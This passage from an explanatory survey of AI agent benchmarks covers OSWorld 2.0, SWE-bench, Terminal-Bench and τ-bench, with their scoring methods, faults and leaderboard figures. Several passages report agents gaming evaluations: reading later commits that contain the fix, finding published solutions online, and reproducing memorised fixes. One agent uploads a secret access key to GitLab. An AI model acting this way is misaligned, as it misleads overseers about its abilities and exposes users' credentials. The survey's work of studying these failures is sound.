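At launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a partial score of 54.8% and a binary score of 20.6%. Completed tasks account for 20.6 points of the partial score, so Opus 4.8 earned an average of 43% of the credit on the tasks it failed. Agents mostly handled individual actions well. They more often failed because they forgot a constraint, missed a message that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work.

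The final state can also look right even when the agent has done harm. In one run, an agent uploaded a project to GitLab as requested but included a file containing a secret access key. This kind of damage does not lower the task score, but a separate safety report covers it.

Scores rose quickly over the following months, but different laboratories ran different versions of the benchmark. OpenAI's figures of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol are partial scores on the offline subset of the August release, meaning the tasks that work without internet access. Steel, a company that keeps a public list of results, records the release and settings behind each score:

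| Model | Partial | Binary | Version | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | June release | XLANG Lab |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | June release | XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | not stated | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | not given | August release, offline subset | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | August release | Meta |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | not stated | Snorkel AI |
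| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | not given | August release, offline subset | Google |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | not given | August release, offline subset | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not given | August release, offline subset | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | August release, modified tasks and grading | Anthropic |

Snorkel AI, a data company, helped create the benchmark but doesn't make the models in the table. Its score for GPT-5.6 Sol is three points below OpenAI's, perhaps because of the offline subset. Claude Fable 5.1's lead is harder to interpret because Anthropic changed the tasks and the grading. The table shows that leading models now earn around 70% of the credit, but the highest binary score is still below 50%.

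Steel lists no OSWorld 2.0 score for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which both came out in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Frozen copies and the live web

WebArena uses copies of websites because the live ones change and many of them block automated visitors. Every agent starts from the same pages, and a researcher can repeat a run a year later. An agent can also delete reviews or buy things without affecting anyone.

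The drawback is that developers can tailor their agents to the copied sites. WebArena has a handful of sites and many tasks built from the same templates, so a tip about where to find a menu on its GitLab site can help with dozens of tasks. The extra instructions in *Surfer 2* may have helped in this way. A model could also have trained on the published tasks. Either could raise the score without making the agent better at using an unfamiliar website.

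BrowseComp uses the live web, so its agents face the same messy pages and poor search results that a person would. But a page with the evidence may disappear, and two agents with different search engines don't take quite the same test. Answers can also leak. OpenAI encrypts the questions it distributes to keep them out of search results and training data, but anyone who publishes a question with its answer makes that answer easy to find. OpenAI has already done this with the Dartmouth question, which it published with its answer as an example.

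BrowseComp-Plus, which Chen, Ma and colleagues released in August 2025, keeps 830 of BrowseComp's questions but replaces the web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. For each question, people checked that the collection contained documents supporting the answer. The researchers also added documents that look relevant but don't help, because searching only useful pages would be too easy.

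With a fixed collection, researchers can tell whether an agent failed to find the evidence or found it and drew the wrong conclusion. Let $E$ mean that the agent found the documents it needed. Then

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(E)\,P(\text{correct} \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(\text{correct} \mid \text{not } E).$$

On the open web, usually only an agent's overall success rate is known. Suppose two agents both answer 60% of the questions correctly and never succeed without the evidence. One finds the evidence for 60% of the questions and always uses it correctly. The other finds it for 90% but draws the right conclusion only two times in three. The first needs a better search method, and the second needs to reason better about what it reads.

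Researchers can also change the search tool while keeping the model and the documents the same. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method. It answered 70.1%, with fewer searches, when it used a search model that compares meanings. In an ordinary BrowseComp score, that 14-point difference would have looked like a difference in GPT-5 itself. The fixed documents also let researchers compare a single agent with a team on equal terms. However, developers can learn the collection because it doesn't change, and it is tiny compared with the web.

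OSWorld 2.0 falls between a frozen copy and the live web. XLANG Lab runs its own versions of 31 web services, including email, a bank and a team chat, so that it can set their contents and inspect them afterwards. Some tasks need the internet, and the offline subset excludes them.

### Other people in these tasks

All three benchmarks contain a lot of material written by people. WebArena has forum posts, customer reviews and requests from fellow programmers, BrowseComp's answers come from web pages, and the expense claim in OSWorld 2.0 depends on other people's emails. The agent has to read this material, but it rarely has to consider how anyone will respond. In WebArena's car task, the run ends once the agent has posted the question on the forum, and nobody answers it. In another WebArena task, the agent has to delete a scammer's reviews, and the scammer never complains or reposts them.

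OSWorld 2.0 is a partial exception. In ten of its tasks, the situation changes while the agent works, for instance when a new email arrives. The environment delivers these messages, and the agent doesn't have to negotiate with the sender. Six tasks test whether the agent knows when to consult the user, who is simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The simulated user answers only from facts prepared for the task and has no work of its own that the agent could help or disrupt.

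## Code and terminals: SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench

Software projects usually come with tests, programs that run parts of the code and check the results. This makes coding convenient to benchmark, because a grader can run the tests on the agent's code. SWE-bench takes its tasks and tests from real projects. Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line and tasks that contributors wrote for the benchmark.

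### From a bug report to a score

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues released SWE-bench in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a past change that fixed a reported problem (an "issue") and added or changed tests.

One task comes from Astropy, a library for astronomers. Its function `separability_matrix` works out which outputs of a model depend on which inputs, and a user reported that it gave wrong results when one combined model was nested inside another. A run on this task goes as follows:

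1. The harness restores Astropy's code to the commit, or saved version, just before the fix.
2. The agent receives the code and the text of the issue, but not the developers' fix or the tests that came with it.
3. The agent searches the code, edits files and runs whatever it likes.
4. When the agent stops, the grader adds the developers' tests to the edited code and runs them.

Some of these tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. Call this set $F$. Others passed both before and after, and form a second set, $P$. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, state the rule for success. If $R$ is the code the agent leaves behind, and $\text{pass}_t(R)$ is 1 when test $t$ passes and 0 when it fails, then

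$$\text{resolved}(R) = \prod_{t \in F \cup P} \text{pass}_t(R).$$

A single failed test in either set makes the product zero. The tests in $F$ check that the agent fixed the problem, and those in $P$ check that it broke nothing else. The Astropy developers changed one value on one line, but an agent can write a different fix and still pass.

Claude 2, the best model in 2023, resolved about 2% of the tasks.

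### SWE-bench Verified and its faults

Flaws in the benchmark caused some of that low score. An issue might not mention a detail that the tests required, such as the exact wording of an error message. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 of the tasks. They marked 38% as having unclear descriptions and 61% as having tests that might reject a valid solution. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators then published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that had passed the review. It became the usual test of coding agents.

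The review did not deal with leaks. Aleithan and colleagues (2024) studied a GPT-4 agent's passing patches on the original benchmark. For 33% of them, the issue or its comments already contained the solution. Another 31% had passed tests too weak to show they were correct. Excluding both groups lowered the agent's score from 12.5% to 4.0%.

Agents also found solutions in the repositories. In 2025 researchers at Meta reported that some agents had searched a project's version history and read commits dated after the task, including the fix.

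Models can also learn the solutions in training, because the projects are public. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or specific details of the task text, for some of the tasks. It had also re-examined 138 Verified tasks that its models often failed, and found that at least 59% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct code. A model can pass a test that requires an unstated detail by guessing or remembering that detail, so a very high score on Verified is some reason to suspect memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores.

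The replacements for SWE-bench Verified have longer tasks. In the tasks that Tan and colleagues used, the reference fix changes an average of 13 lines for SWE-bench Verified, 361 for SWE-Bench Pro and 730 for DeepSWE. SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, draws on projects whose licences discourage commercial use and on some private code. Claude Fable 5 had already reached 80.3% on it by June 2026, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. DeepSWE, from 2026, uses original tasks.

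OpenAI's results table for GPT-6 Astra includes DeepSWE but no version of SWE-bench. Astra scored 74.1% on DeepSWE, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.8% and Claude Opus 5 73.7%, so it no longer separates the leading models either.

### Terminal-Bench

Agents can use a terminal to write code, but also to set up a network, analyse data or train a model. The first version of Terminal-Bench came out in May 2025 with 80 tasks, each in its own folder:

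```
Dockerfile         builds the container
task.yaml          holds the instruction
solution.sh        a solution that a person has checked
run-tests.sh       starts the tests
test_outputs.py    checks the result
```

The container is an isolated Linux system with its own files and programs. The agent receives the instruction, types commands into a shell and reads the output. After the agent stops, the test script checks the resulting files and programs. The reference solution, which the agent never sees, shows that the task is possible.

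In one task from the first version of Terminal-Bench, the agent had to fit curves to two known peaks in a Raman spectrum, a measurement of scattered light. The data file gave wavelengths in nanometres instead of the usual wavenumbers. The agent looked for the peaks at their wavenumber positions anyway, and the fitting program ran without an error. The agent announced a sanity check but accepted a fit with negative peak heights. The Terminal-Bench team describes the resulting numbers as meaningless. A test of the values can detect this failure even though every command succeeded.

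Agents can use the internet during Terminal-Bench tasks, and some found published solutions there. The Terminal-Bench team responded by scoring such runs zero and requiring a full record of every passing run. Since version 3.0, the instructions have told agents not to look for solutions, which the team found "surprisingly effective". The tests also now run in a separate container, where the agent can't tamper with them.

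### Five versions in sixteen months

The name "Terminal-Bench" covers several tests. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on version 2.0, reported that no agent reached 65%. The other scores here come from lists kept by Snorkel AI, which supports the project, in *Terminal-Bench 4.0* and on its page for version 2.1.

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
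| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | first release | not given |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | harder tasks, better checked | below 65% at publication |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | repairs to 28 tasks | GPT-6 Astra, 87.4% |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | new, harder tasks in seven fields | Claude Opus 5, 42.7% |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, others repaired, more time | Claude Opus 5.5, 64.8% |

The newest models in the list for version 4.0 date from late September 2026, so GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are missing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is second with 61.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol with 58.2% each. The margins of error are about three points either way. The last two models used the same number of tokens, but GPT-6.1 Sol's run cost $600 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $3,300.

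A Terminal-Bench score means little without a version number. Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code scored 83.8% on version 2.1, 33.8% on version 3.0 and 44.5% on version 4.0. Changes in the benchmark probably explain much of the rise from 3.0 to 4.0. Snorkel AI reports that agents had failed some 3.0 tasks because they ran out of time or computing power, not because the tasks were too hard. Version 4.0 gives agents eight hours per task.

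The Terminal-Bench team now numbers its releases so that users can tell which scores are still valid. If the first number changes, agents must run the tasks again. If only the second changes, the old runs must be regraded, and if only the third changes, the old scores stand.

### How much do faulty tasks matter?

Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench allows an unusually clean comparison with the earlier version, because the team repaired tasks without adding or removing any. The team found three kinds of fault. Nine tasks depended on something on the internet that had since changed. Eight gave too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. In others, the tests didn't match the instructions. For example, one task required a PostgreSQL query, but its tests checked for the output of a different database system.

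Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, compared 19 agents before and after the repairs. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the order of the agents barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Faulty tasks therefore did more damage to the claim that an agent can do a given share of the work than to the claim that one agent is better than another. (A rank correlation that high still leaves room for close neighbours to swap places.)

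The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to help designers find such faults before release. It has three parts:

- **Task validity:** an agent can succeed only if it has the skill in question, and an agent with that skill can succeed. A leaked solution breaks the first condition, and an outdated download link breaks the second.
- **Outcome validity:** a pass means success.
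- **Reporting:** the designers disclose known flaws, give the statistical uncertainty and explain what the scores mean.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found relative errors of up to 100%, which can double a score. They found the inflated scores on KernelBench and SWE-Lancer in this review. SWE-bench Verified also failed the check on outcome validity because its tests were insufficient. The UTBoost project wrote more tests for the benchmark and had to correct 24% of its leaderboard entries. Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, which reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

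A checklist used once, before release, can't catch a fault that appears later, as with the nine tasks whose internet sources changed.

### The same model in two harnesses

Terminal-Bench also provides a controlled comparison of harnesses. Its team built a deliberately simple agent called Terminus, which gives any model a terminal window and nothing else. On version 2.1, a team member ran six models both in Terminus 2, the newer version, and in the harness made by the model's own developer. These are the results from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard:

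| Model | Terminus 2 | Developer's harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83.4% | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.6% | 78.9% | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 69.7% | +3.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 83.1% | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 66.3% | −8.1 |

Each score has a margin of two to three points. Treating the two runs as independent, the margin on a difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, so for GPT-5.5 it is

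$$\sqrt{2.4^2 + 2.2^2} \approx 3.3.$$

By that measure, the differences for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3 Pro are larger than the noise, and those for the other three models are not. Most models did better in the harness their developer built for them, but Gemini 3 Pro did much worse. It was level with Opus 4.8 when both ran in Terminus 2, but almost 13 points behind when each ran in its own developer's harness.

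A company choosing a product wants the model's score in the harness it plans to use, while a researcher comparing models may prefer to test them all in the same harness. Even then, the harness can suit one model better than another. Epoch AI lists Terminal-Bench results by model and agent together for this reason, and because some harnesses adjust how long a model reasons in ways an evaluator can't control.

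Published scores also vary with who ran the test. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives two more scores for GPT-5.5 on version 2.1. OpenAI reported 88.0%, while Anthropic got about 81% with a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent. Including the two in the table, the model has four scores on the same set of tasks, and they span almost ten points.

The list for version 4.0 also mixes harnesses. Most models from the largest laboratories ran in their developers' own harnesses, but Gemini 3.8 Flash ran in mini-SWE-agent and scored 19.1%. The harness may explain some of that low score, since the model matches the leaders on DeepSWE.

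The instructions in a harness can also matter. On FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, OpenAI used a message similar to one in its own product to tell GPT-6 Astra to avoid unnecessary test files and follow the project's conventions. Astra scored 53.3% on the main set, almost the same as Claude Fable 5's 53.5%.

The largest gap is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unstated rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features and 62.7% with a neutral one. The first harness preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. The same two settings had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

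### Work the models haven't seen

A public benchmark gives developers a target, and they may train on similar tasks even if they never train on the benchmark's own. Epoch AI has tried to avoid this by testing agents on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects.

The trial began with one Epoch AI researcher, Anson Ho, who tried to hand several of his tasks to agents in February 2026. The agents failed all of them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked fine at first, but it had so many problems with style and facts that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch. Another agent had to move an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter, and Epoch AI reports that it had trouble with the footnotes.

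In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) described a larger set of tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the points in the grading guide. The newer models in Hong's November round still fell short of the standard for employees.

These tasks are a better sample of office work than bug fixes are, and the people grading them know what they need. But the tasks come from one small research organisation, whose staff both choose them and judge the results. The trial is good evidence that agents with high benchmark scores can't yet replace an employee there. It is weaker evidence about programming, since much of the work isn't code.

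Real-SWE tests programming directly, using private code that the company Specific Labs licensed from other companies. Specific Labs tested eight models on it in September 2026 (*Introducing Real-SWE*, 2026). One task is to repair an invoicing service that has stopped charging tax. The agent has to work out which businesses set their own rate, which use an outside tax service and which customers are exempt, and then report each settled sale to the tax service.

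Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code did best with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness with 33.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%, although it is within two points of Astra on DeepSWE.

Private code makes it unlikely that a model has seen the solution, and eight runs per task is more than most benchmarks use. The trouble is that there are only ten tasks. If all 80 of a model's runs were independent, the standard error of a 38.8% score would be about 5 points. But runs on the same task tend to end the same way. In the extreme case, where all eight always do, the 80 runs contain only ten separate results, and the standard error is

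$$\sqrt{\frac{0.388 \times 0.612}{10}} \approx 0.15,$$

or 15 points. Fable 5.1's lead over Astra amounts to four runs out of 80. The order of the models therefore means little, and outsiders can't inspect the private tasks for the kinds of fault that turned up in SWE-bench. Nor does the low top score show that the models had memorised the public benchmarks, because the Real-SWE tasks may simply be harder or vaguer. Specific Labs itself calls its instructions slightly underspecified.

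### When a user edits the code

In all of these tests, nobody else changes the files while the agent works. But Tan and colleagues analysed a collection of real coding sessions and found that users had changed the code themselves in 59% of them. Their benchmark, SWE-Touch, released in August 2026, adds such changes to existing tasks.

The edits are wrong on purpose. Tan and colleagues prepare and deliver them in four steps:

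1. Three models attempt the task, and a program finds the parts of the code that their attempts have in common.
2. A separate agent writes a small, plausible edit near those parts that conflicts with what the task requires. On SWE-bench Verified, the edits average seven lines.
3. A program runs the tests in $F$ on three versions of the code. The original code with the edit alone must fail, the code with the reference fix alone must pass, and the code with both must fail. This rules out edits that solve the task or do no harm.
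4. During the real run, the program inserts the edit when the agent opens or changes that part of the code. A simulated user sends a message with it, such as "I tested this change locally. Please keep it as written." This can happen up to three times.

Nine models attempted 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, three times with the edits and three times without. Of the runs that failed with the edits on tasks the model had solved without them, the last column gives the share in which the agent changed or removed the user's code.

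| Model | Without edits | With edits | Change | Agent revised the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 | 52.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 | 18.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | −9.5 | 15.4% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 | 15.9% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | −4.3 | 49.1% |
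| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6.0 | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 | 24.5% |

The average loss was 7.7 points, but losses varied widely between models with similar scores when working alone. MiniMax M2.7 fell from third place without the edits to eighth with them.

Two controls help explain the loss. Harmless edits that pointed in the right direction changed the average score of seven models by only 0.1 points, so interruption wasn't the problem. Tan and colleagues also tested the user's message and the edit separately on four models. The message alone changed scores by −2 to +3 points, while the edit alone lowered every score, by up to 9.5 points, so the agents were mostly failing to deal with the changed code.

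The user's conflicting code was still active at the end in 63% of the failures in the last column's group. Claude Opus 4.8 left the conflict in place in only 17% of its failures. More often, in 38%, it replaced the user's code with something else that was wrong.

Results on longer tasks are less certain. Opus 4.8's score did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro but fell 10 points on DeepSWE. With 25 tasks run twice each, that is a difference of five runs out of 50.

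The scoring also penalises agents that obey the user. The user asks for the code to stay as it is, but the issue requires something else, and the hidden tests always check for what the issue requires. A real agent might resolve this conflict by asking. Under this scoring, an agent that habitually reverts other people's edits could do well. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured responses to one kind of conflict, not collaboration in general, and suggest adding helpful and partly correct edits.

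The simulated user can adapt its message to the agent's earlier actions, but the edit is fixed before the run starts. As in OSWorld 2.0, the user has no work of its own, unlike a second coding agent in the same repository.

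## Customer service with a simulated user: τ-bench and τ²-bench

A coding agent usually gets the whole task at the start, but a customer-service agent has to ask customers what they want and sometimes has to refuse their requests. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents for businesses, released τ-bench in June 2024 to test this kind of work. In each task, a second language model plays the customer.

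### A customer, a policy and a database

τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. The shop's database lists 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The airline's lists 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. All of these records are invented. The agent has tools for reading and changing them, and a written policy that it must follow even where the tools would let it do something else. For example, according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*, an encyclopedia article, the airline's booking tool may accept a number of bags without working out the charge, which depends on the customer's membership tier and cabin class.

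The model that plays the customer gets a private instruction. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer named Ivan Hernandez, who wants to know when his order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If he can't, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund goes to a gift card. The customer's prompt also instructs the model to reveal information gradually, as the agent asks for it.

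Suppose the order hasn't shipped and Ivan paid by credit card. A correct run would go like this:

1. Ivan asks when the order will arrive. The policy requires the agent to identify him first. He doesn't remember his email address, so he gives his name and zip code.
2. The agent looks up the order and tells him that it hasn't shipped.
3. He asks to cancel the air purifier. The policy lets customers change the options of an item in a pending order but not remove the item, so the agent refuses.
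4. He asks to cancel the whole order. The agent explains that the refund would go back to his credit card.
5. He decides to keep the order, and the conversation ends.

The grader compares the final database with a stored one. In this example, the database should not have changed, so an agent that cancelled the order at step 4 without mentioning the refund would fail. In some tasks the grader also searches the agent's messages for required facts, such as an amount of money, and a run must pass both checks.

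As with other state-based checks, the designer may overlook an acceptable outcome. The same policy lets customers change the payment method on a pending order to a gift card with enough money on it. If Ivan had such a card, an agent could arguably change the payment method, cancel the order and get him the refund he wanted. A grader that checked for an unchanged database would fail that run.

In 2024, GPT-4o did best, completing 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Sierra's researchers read 36 of its failed retail runs. In a third of them, the agent gave a tool a wrong argument, such as the wrong item number. In a quarter, it made a wrong decision, such as choosing an action the policy forbids.

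### Succeeding every time

GPT-4o passed more than 60% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of passing the same task in all of eight attempts was below 25%. Sierra's researchers introduced pass^k to measure this kind of consistency. It is the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, whereas the older pass@k is the chance that at least one does.

Suppose an agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ of those attempts, and $\binom{c}{k}$ of them contain only successes. The estimates for that task are therefore

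$$\text{all } k \text{ succeed: } \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{at least one succeeds: } 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Averaging the first over all tasks gives pass^k, and averaging the second gives pass@k. With eight attempts, six successes and $k = 4$,

$$\frac{\binom{6}{4}}{\binom{8}{4}} = \frac{15}{70} \approx 21\%, \qquad 1 - \frac{\binom{2}{4}}{\binom{8}{4}} = 1 - \frac{0}{70} = 100\%.$$

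The second figure is 100% because the agent failed only twice, so any four attempts include a success.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts in any given set succeed with probability $p^k$. The fraction of sets that contain only successes therefore has an expected value of exactly $p^k$. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power instead gives $(6/8)^4 \approx 32\%$, but this method's estimates are too high on average.

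Because pass^k is averaged over tasks, it also depends on how an agent's failures are spread across them. Suppose two agents each pass half of their attempts. One passes the same half of the tasks every time, so its pass^4 is 50%. The other has an even chance of passing any task on each attempt, so its pass^4 is about 6%. A company could give the first agent only the kinds of request it handles well, but it couldn't do that with the second, which is equally unreliable on all of them.

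pass@k suits work in which someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as code with tests. pass^k suits customer service, where each customer gets one attempt. However, it doesn't measure the agent's consistency alone. In the original experiments, the customer model ran at a setting that varied its wording from run to run, while the agent ran at the least random setting. Some of the variation in results therefore came from the customer.

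### A customer with a phone

In technical support, the customer often has to do part of the work, such as restarting a phone. τ²-bench, released in June 2025, adds a telecom domain in which the simulated user has 30 tools for checking and changing a simulated phone. The agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records, but it can't see the phone and has to rely on what the user reports.

In one task, John Smith's phone has no service. Before the conversation starts, the harness turns on airplane mode and dislodges the SIM card. The agent looks up his account and asks him to check the connection. The user model, playing Smith, calls `get_network_status()` and reports that airplane mode is on. It calls `toggle_airplane_mode()` when the agent asks, but there is still no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card and has the user take it out and put it back, which restores service. The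 grader checks only that the phone is connected.

Barres and colleagues model this as a Dec-POMDP, a framework for actors who share a reward but observe the situation differently. The state consists of both databases and the conversation history, and only one side acts at a time.

A program builds the tasks from small parts. Each part is a fault with three sets of functions:

- one to cause the fault, such as `set_airplane_mode(True)`
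- one to repair it, such as `toggle_airplane_mode()`
- one to check the result, such as `assert_service_status("connected")`

The program creates each task by combining faults, taking at most one from each of 15 groups. It then checks that the task is solved once all the repairs are done, and not before. This produced 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues chose 114 with two to nine faults each. Some users also have a persona, such as a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms.

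### Acting alone and guiding a user

GPT-4.1 passed 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks, but only 34% of the telecom tasks. o4-mini passed 42% of the telecom tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 49%.

To find out why, Barres and colleagues also gave the agent a written summary of the problem and all the tools, including those for the phone. With no user to guide, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher and o4-mini 25 points higher, reaching about 52% and 67%.

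The faults and the final check are the same in both settings, so the difference comes from having to work through the user, not from harder repairs. Working through the user adds three difficulties, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The agent has to draw out information that would have been in the written summary. It has to give instructions that the user can follow, one at a time, because the user model's prompt forbids doing several actions at once. Any mistakes the user model makes also hurt the agent's performance.

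In a third setting, the agent received the full list of correct actions but still had to get the user to carry out the ones on the user's phone. Both models did better than in the normal setting, and o4-mini gained more, so some of the failures in the normal setting came from not knowing what to do. Long tasks were hard with or without a user. On tasks that needed more than seven actions, success with a user fell to nearly zero, and the advantage of working alone shrank from 30 or 40 points to less than 20.

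### How much coordination is this?

In its announcement, Sierra presented *τ²-bench* as a test of cooperation in which agents must treat the user as an actor and reason about the user's likely actions. Barres and colleagues describe it more narrowly, writing that they are not trying to solve "a pure multi-agent problem" and that the evaluation focuses on the agent.

The narrower claim fits the design better. The simulated user's prompt allows it to use a tool only when the agent asks, and to request clarification if it doesn't know which tool to use. The simulated user has no plan of its own and doesn't change the phone while the agent is busy with something else. The agent has to keep track of what the user has seen and done, which is part of coordination, but it doesn't have to predict what a partner with its own plans will do next or agree on who does what.

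The user also gets no score. τ²-bench fixes the user's policy and varies only the agent's, so the user is in effect part of the environment, like the baseline player in AgentBench's card game, and changing the user model changes the test. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) ran the same agents with two user models. DeepSeek 3.1 passed 53% of the telecom tasks when Gemini 3 Flash played the user and 80% when GPT-5.2 did. In retail, a GPT-5.2 agent passed 92% with the Gemini user and 69% with a copy of itself as the user. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 13 points on 114 tasks.

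### Mistakes by the simulated user

A run may fail because the user model made an error. Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the user. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

| Domain | Conversations | With any user error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
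| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

In one retail conversation, the customer confirmed a change to an order and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the change. In an airline conversation, the customer should have asked for a human agent when a flight was unavailable but agreed to look at other flights instead.

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the user's tools, which let the user model check a simulated phone instead of inventing what it shows. In all eight telecom errors, the user signalled a transfer to a human before the agent had made it.

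These errors probably don't explain most of the 18 points that GPT-4.1 lost when it had to guide a user. Even if every critical error turned a success into a failure, a 6% error rate would account for only 6 of those points. But the 6% comes from three conversations out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

Later results are mixed. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark in which agents can ask a simulated user for help, reports that only 4 of 312 user replies (1.3%) were wrong. Its GPT-5.5 agent scored about the same whichever model played the user. The 1.3% error rate is per reply, however, whereas the figures in the table are per conversation. If errors were independent, about 12% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one. In *τ-Voice*, a spoken version of τ-bench, the agent's behaviour caused 79% to 90% of the failures, and the remaining 10%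 to 21% had other causes.

Developers can also choose the user model more carefully. For *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, researchers tried several open-weight models as the simulated user and used GPT-5.6 Sol to check them for errors. They chose GLM-5.2, which made the fewest errors with all three agents and showed no sign of favouring an agent built on the same model.

A user model can also follow its instructions perfectly without behaving like a real customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also used τ-bench, concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. In the most direct test, described in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), real people played the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks while the agent and the grading stayed the same. The paper reports that they behaved differently from simulated users. An error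 count like the one in the table misses much of this difference because reviewers mainly check whether the simulated user followed its instructions.

### τ³-bench and current scores

A Princeton University leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and instructions that contradict the policy. Many of the corrections came from the audit behind *SABER* (2025), a study of which mistakes make agents fail. *SABER* found that each additional departure from the correct number of state-changing actions, such as refunds, cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% in the airline tasks and by 87% to 96% in the retail tasks. This is partly because the benchmark's grader compares databases, which only those actions change.

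Sierra included the corrections in τ³-bench, released in March 2026. The release changed 27 airline tasks and 26 retail tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru. Some of the original tasks required actions that the policy forbids or payment methods that the customer didn't have, and others required the agent to exchange an item for the identical item. The models Sierra retested gained 14 to 20 points on the airline tasks. On the retail tasks, the changes ranged from a small loss to a gain of about 5.5 points. Airline scores from before March 2026 are therefore not comparable with later ones.

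Sierra's announcement of the new version, *τ³-Bench*, also describes a banking domain. The agent has to search 698 documents for the rules, and it learns about some of its tools from those documents. GPT-5.2 passed about 25% of the tasks at launch. Even when the agent received exactly the documents it needed, it passed only 40%, so searching was not the only difficulty.

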